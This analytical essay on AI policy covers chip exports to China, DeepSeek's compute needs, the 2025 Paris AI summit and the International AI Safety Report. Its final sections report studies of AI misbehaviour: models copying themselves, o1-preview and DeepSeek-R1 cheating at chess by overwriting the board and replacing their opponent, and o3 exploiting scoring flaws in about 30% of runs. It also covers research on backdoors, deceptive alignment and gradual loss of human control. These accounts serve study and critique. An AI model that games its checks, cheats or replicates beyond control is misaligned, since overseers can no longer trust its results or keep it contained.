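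The H200 decision could have ended the shortage that Amodei was counting on. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million sellers had asked to ship. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports these figures from a congressional committee. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as alleged military-backed companies.

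Few of the H200s reached mainland China. A senior Commerce Department official told Congress on 14 July of only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). This time the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted the country's companies to depend less on American technology. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that China was admitting a limited number. Companies had to keep most of their American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland.

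AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by November. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of these licensed products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. If those sales covered all 600,000 chips, each would have sold for only $4,000, far below the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips as sales or the estimate is too high. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more.

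Amodei had called well-enforced export controls "the only thing" that could keep China from getting millions of chips. He had not considered that China might refuse the chips, but in 2026 its own import policy kept out hundreds of thousands that Washington had been willing to sell.

BIS (2026) says the November rule aims to stop Chinese companies from getting around restrictions on shipments by renting chips in foreign data centres. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same score, so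 a rented cluster of that size would be almost three times the limit.

The rule also counts chips across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and work as one. A company therefore might not avoid the limit by splitting a training run between several sites, as Streaming DiLoCo allows. But the supplier has to know how customers will use the chips, and Clark worried about training that nobody would notice.

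Morrison Foerster lists several other changes. Because of the risk that chips will be diverted, the rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies. Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS also formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights. The new restrictions thus target building and running models and don't address the copying that worried Clark.

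### Is China short of compute?

The most direct evidence comes from remarks that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly made to investors, which Chinese media published in July 2026. According to *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026), he said that China was 6 to 18 months behind the United States in AI, mainly because it had less computing power. In the extracts printed in 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026), he says that DeepSeek believes in scaling and that only a lack of compute keeps it from going further. He also attributes the gap in talent to a lack of chips, because researchers with less compute can run fewer experiments.

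Liang also said he needed 200,000 Huawei Ascend 950 chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could supply only 16,000. Huawei expected to make 750,000 in 2026 for all of China's AI companies, so DeepSeek alone wanted more than a quarter of them. The 879,000 American chips that Washington approved in six months exceed Huawei's expected output for all of 2026.

Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* notes that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes, and Bloomberg had not verified the transcript circulating online. Fortune (2026) gives the transcript some indirect support, reporting that DeepSeek suspended a new round of fundraising partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports about his comments. Because he was raising money, Liang had a reason to stress how much hardware he needed, but he had no obvious reason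 to help the American case for export controls.

If the remarks are genuine, they support Clark and Amodei on the importance of compute, and they come from the company that had supposedly proved the opposite. They do not show that the controls caused the whole shortage, since Liang also said that China invests less money in AI and spreads its chips across too many companies. He also thought Nvidia was quickly losing its CUDA software advantage, partly because AI can now write the code that rival chips need.

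China's domestic supply is growing. Transformer reported in the same month that the Chinese company Zhipu AI had built a one-gigawatt data centre using only domestic chips. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* says Liang expected Huawei to start delivering chips for training as early as the fourth quarter. Even so, he expected Huawei's production to fall short for at least three more years, well past the date by which Amodei expected the decisive models to arrive.

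## What happened at the Paris summit, and what did the newsletter say about safety that month?

Governments had begun to discuss the risks of powerful AI together at summits at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. The third summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, began twelve days after the International AI Safety Report came out.

### The International AI Safety Report

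The countries at Bletchley had agreed to support a joint scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the group of 96 experts who produced the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The British government helped run the project but gave the experts full control of the content. The report covers general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, and recommends no policies.

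The experts sorted the risks into three classes.

| Class | Risks | An example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | In new experiments, a model sometimes planned the production of biological weapons better than human experts with internet access |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable answers, bias, loss of control | Models often show bias on race, gender, age or political opinion |
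| Systemic risks | Job losses, a research gap between countries, market concentration, environmental damage, loss of privacy, copyright infringement | AI's use of energy, water and raw materials has grown rapidly |

Some of these harms, such as scams, fake sexual images and biased answers, were already well established. Developers could reduce them, but no combination of methods fully solved them. The evidence on weapons was newer. One AI company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from low to medium, although building a biological weapon would still take substantial expertise and resources.

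The experts disagreed most about the future. Some expected slow progress over the next few years, and others expected extremely rapid progress. They defined loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, and reported a broad consensus that existing models were not capable of this. Some experts considered loss of control implausible within the next several years, some considered it likely, and others thought the probability was modest but the consequences severe enough to deserve attention.

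This leaves governments with what the experts called an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may spend effort on a risk that never appears, but if they wait for proof, a new ability may arrive before they are ready. Student cheating, for example, went from negligible to widespread within a year of good chatbots becoming available.

The experts considered only evidence published before 5 December 2024, so DeepSeek-R1 appears only in a note that Bengio added before publication. Their discussion of open-weight models still supports Clark's argument about R1, and they added that nobody can ensure every downloaded copy gets safety updates. They also described an emerging agreement that governments should judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. By that test, R1 was risky only to the extent that it could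 do harmful things that earlier models could not.

### Why France changed the subject

The Bletchley summit focused narrowly on the most advanced models and dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. About 100 people attended, and 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration calling for cooperation. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to identify and manage severe risks from their own models.

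France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and hosted more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. It chose five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three aims: to give many more people access to reliable AI, make AI less harmful to the environment, and make global AI governance effective and inclusive.

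Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for AI, gave her reasons in a podcast interview quoted in *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025). She said safety tends to focus on risks and so keeps people from "being on the front foot". After two summits, she also wanted to show the public that governments were "not just meeting to meet".

The wider agenda had some scientific support, since the safety report lists jobs, energy use and market concentration as systemic risks. Bouverot's view of loss of control is harder to defend. She said there was no evidence of that risk today, and Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that she dismissed existential risks to humanity as "science fiction". The experts agreed with her about existing models but were divided about the next several years, which a summit can still influence. In an article published three days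 after the summit, however, Bouverot (2025) listed loss of control among the concerns AI raises.

DeepSeek may also have influenced the mood. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), the political scientist Rob Reich says attention shifted from safety to opportunity because of French ambition, the open-source movement and R1, which had intensified the focus on geopolitical competition.

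### The statement and who signed it

The signatories promised to widen access to AI, avoid market concentration, make AI sustainable and improve international coordination. Their concrete projects were a platform for public-interest AI, a network of observatories on AI's effects on jobs, and an observatory on AI's energy use, set up with the International Energy Agency. Only one short paragraph is mainly about safety. In it, they praised the earlier summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". The text does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

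The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. China and India signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines, which had all signed at Bletchley, were also missing from the list.

A British government spokesperson said the statement did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal adequately with harder questions of national security. Reuters also quoted the explanation that Britain signs only what is in its national interest.

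The United States gave no immediate reason. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that *The Times* reported the US had demanded that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The published statement leaves out existential risk but mentions the UN and the environment several times. If *The Times* was right, the drafters met only the demand on existential risk, which also removed what the British said was missing.

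### Vance's speech

Vice President J. D. Vance spoke on the second day. Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) has the transcript, in which he says he has not come to talk about AI safety: "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." He made four main points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States wanted to be other countries' partner of choice.
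- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool of censorship.
- The administration would pursue AI growth that created jobs. Vance said that AI would "never replace human beings".

Vance also criticised the EU's rules on online content and data protection, and promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with American chips. The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* opens with his best-known line, that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". But The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025) reports that he said this did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window".

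Vance suspected that large companies ask for safety rules to keep out smaller competitors. The forecaster Peter Wildeford agreed with much of the speech but rejected this part. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, he pointed out that big technology companies generally lobby against regulation. He also thought Vance had no solid evidence for his promise about jobs.

### What the critics wanted

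Safety advocates objected mainly to what France had left out. Bengio said world leaders needed to take the risks much more seriously, given the science, and that the summit had "missed this opportunity". Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that the organisers had sent discussion of the safety report to a back room, and that companies' safety plans were discussed only at events in hotels around Paris. He found that even present-day harms received little attention. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign. Zvi was the harshest critic, writing in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that governments had coordinated against safety.

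The summits did lead some companies to publish new safety commitments. Wildeford noted that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI had done so before the Paris meeting, as companies had promised in Seoul. The French company Mistral had made the same promise but published nothing, and no one seemed to mind. Voluntary commitments depend on somebody noticing when a company breaks them, and they got too little attention at the Paris summit for that to happen.

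The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, had a different complaint. Its co-directors, Kak and Myers West, attended as delegates and supported France's plan for public-interest AI. But they feared that the "false urgency of the global AI arms race" would defeat the plan by handing more power to a few companies. They wanted a role for workers in deciding whether and how employers use AI, limits on data centres based on what the planet can sustain, and less enthusiasm for military AI. They thought the governments courting the industry had stopped representing the public.

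The two groups of critics agreed that governments were racing, but they wanted different remedies. Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed moving extreme risks from the general summits to a smaller process, with technical experts and a narrow focus on the most advanced models. He argued that the United States would find this easier to accept because it would not require rules for the whole economy. But it would do little to address the concerns of Kak and Myers West, which are about the economy.

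The meeting was a commercial success for France. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the mood was optimistic. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that "the biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

### Anthropic's statement and the Economic Index

Several reports quote Amodei as calling the summit a "missed opportunity". The statement Anthropic published begins by thanking the French government and ends by saying that, at the next summit, "we should not repeat this missed opportunity". That wording is softer than the headlines suggest.

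Anthropic wanted the next summit to focus on three subjects. First, democracies should stay ahead in AI, which would require more attention to the supply of chips. Second, governments should make companies disclose their safety plans and should help measure the most serious risks. Third, governments should track AI's effects on the economy and eventually make sure everyone shares in the gains. The company repeated Amodei's forecast that very powerful AI could arrive by 2026 or 2027, and said it would almost certainly come by 2030.

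This was Anthropic's position, and Clark did not print it in his newsletter. It differed from the positions of both groups of critics. Anthropic agreed with the safety advocates about extreme risks, but it also wanted democracies to win the race that Kak and Myers West wanted to stop.

Clark's public work that week was on the third subject. On 10 February, Anthropic published its Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude at work. Researchers took about a million conversations from a seven-day period and kept those about work. Axios' *Paris AI summit's high stakes* (2025) reports that people worked with the model in 57% of the use, and the model did the task directly in 43%. It also reports that computer and mathematical work, mostly software engineering, made up 37.2% of queries, followed by arts and media with 10.3%.

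Clark told Axios that "society needs information about what that is doing to the world". He also said that AI developers, unlike car makers, do not know the full capabilities of what they sell. The index's figures describe Claude's users, many of whom are programmers, so they are a poor guide to the economy as a whole. Chat logs also can't show whether employers later need fewer people. None of the February issues has an item on the index.

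### After Paris

Within days of the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department also dropped "safety" from the name of its institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Bouverot gave a keynote and took a cautious position on safety and sustainability, according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale*.

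The second edition of the safety report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out the same month. Its list of risks is narrower than the first edition's, while the summits were widening theirs. It keeps the three classes of risk and adds a section on risks to human autonomy, but has no separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment or market concentration.

### Models that copy themselves

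Clark did not report on any of this diplomacy, but in issue 398, a week before the summit, he argued for international cooperation. He covered a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, in which researchers told AI systems to replicate themselves and then left them alone. A system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in five of ten trials, and one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine of ten. With so few trials, the difference could easily be chance.

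Clark concluded that existing systems could take actions that would put them "out of the reach of human control". He saw no major evidence yet that they tended to do so, though he found hints of it in papers on OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3. If models developed a strong tendency to replicate and nobody noticed, he wrote, humanity would be in a lot of trouble. He therefore thought China and the United States would have to work together on such problems despite their rivalry.

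The main objection is that the study tested whether a model could follow an instruction to copy itself on a computer that the researchers had equipped with helper tools. The researchers still control a copy on that computer because they can delete it. To escape, a model would also have to find computers elsewhere and keep running while people tried to stop it. Clark's conclusion therefore goes further than the result and conflicts with the consensus that Bengio's experts had reported five days earlier.

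Later tests supported the experts. In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published results for five leading models on a broader set of the skills involved. The models managed many of the separate steps but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat, though they were improving quickly.

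Clark's argument for cooperation does not depend on the exact result. Both countries would suffer if a model escaped, whoever had built it. Ó hÉigeartaigh also met Chinese experts in Paris who were calling for joint work on AI risk. But the American government was more interested in winning, and Clark's own company wanted democracies to stay ahead. A country can try to cooperate and stay ahead at the same time, but it will find it harder to share safety research with a rival it is trying to deprive of chips.

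### Losing control gradually

The same issue covered *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by researchers from Charles University in Prague, the University of Toronto and other institutions. The researchers argue that people could lose control of society even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because they need human workers, audiences and citizens. As AI replaces people in these roles, that need weakens and people lose influence.

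The researchers describe three routes:

- **Economic:** When companies expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to train people for it, so they put the money into AI instead. Human skills then decline before the machines have fully replaced them.
- **Cultural:** AI already produces text, images and video for people. It may increasingly become the audience as well, for instance if advertisers design images to attract AI agents, and people would then have less say in their own culture.
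- **Political:** A government that gets much of its income from AI depends less on its citizens' work and taxes. The researchers compare this with states that live on oil or other natural resources, where rulers have less need to listen to the public. AI could also help security services to stop protests before they begin.

Clark found this persuasive. He compared even a successful future with AI to an invasion by friendly, very intelligent aliens who join the economy, and he expected people to struggle to keep any control.

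The paper's argument is theoretical and relies on two assumptions that people can reasonably doubt. One is that AI will replace human labour almost everywhere. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, many economists expect new jobs to make up for some or all of the losses. The other is that people will not use their remaining power in time. Norway stayed democratic after becoming rich from oil because it already had strong institutions, which suggests that much depends on how quickly the change comes and on what governments do beforehand.

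The researchers also proposed ways to notice the problem early, such as tracking how AI use relates to economic activity and watching for laws that become too complex for people to understand. Anthropic's Economic Index, published a week after Clark's summary, is a small start on the first.

### Money for safety research

In issue 399, Clark encouraged readers to apply for grants from Open Philanthropy. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $5 million. The call listed 21 research areas in five groups:

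- attacks on models, including hidden backdoors
- sophisticated misbehaviour, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims
- the inner workings of models
- theoretical grounds for trusting a model, including ways to estimate how often it will do something rare and harmful
- new approaches to reducing AI risk

Clark liked that the funder cared less about credentials than traditional grant-makers do. The sum was large for an academic field but tiny compared with the industry's spending. Macron announced about $113 billion of investment in France, more than 2,800 times as much, although investors will spread it over several years and spend much of it on buildings and chips.

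### Cheating at chess

Issue 401 covered an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour. The researchers told several models to beat Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and gave them access to the files that ran the game. Two reasoning models, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, sometimes cheated. In different games, o1-preview ran a second copy of Stockfish to choose its moves, replaced its opponent and overwrote the position on the board. The non-reasoning models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated only when the researchers specifically prompted them to.

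Clark compared the models to entrepreneurs who exploit legal grey areas and accountants who read the tax code creatively. He expected AI systems to behave the same way whenever breaking the rules helped them win, and he pointed to Sakana's faulty kernels as another case. His comparison understates what o1-preview did, because changing the position on the board breaks the rules of chess, while an accountant who uses a loophole still follows the letter of the law.

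Palisade arguably invited this behaviour. It gave the models a goal they could hardly reach by playing fair and a way to reach it by cheating, and a model might have taken the task as a test of its hacking skills. This weakens the study as evidence of how often models will cheat in ordinary use. But the setup does not explain why the reasoning models cheated without prompting and the others did not.

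The same problem later appeared outside chess. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks. Those tasks resemble the work that companies want to hand over to AI, so a developer who trusts the scores could end up using code that does not work.
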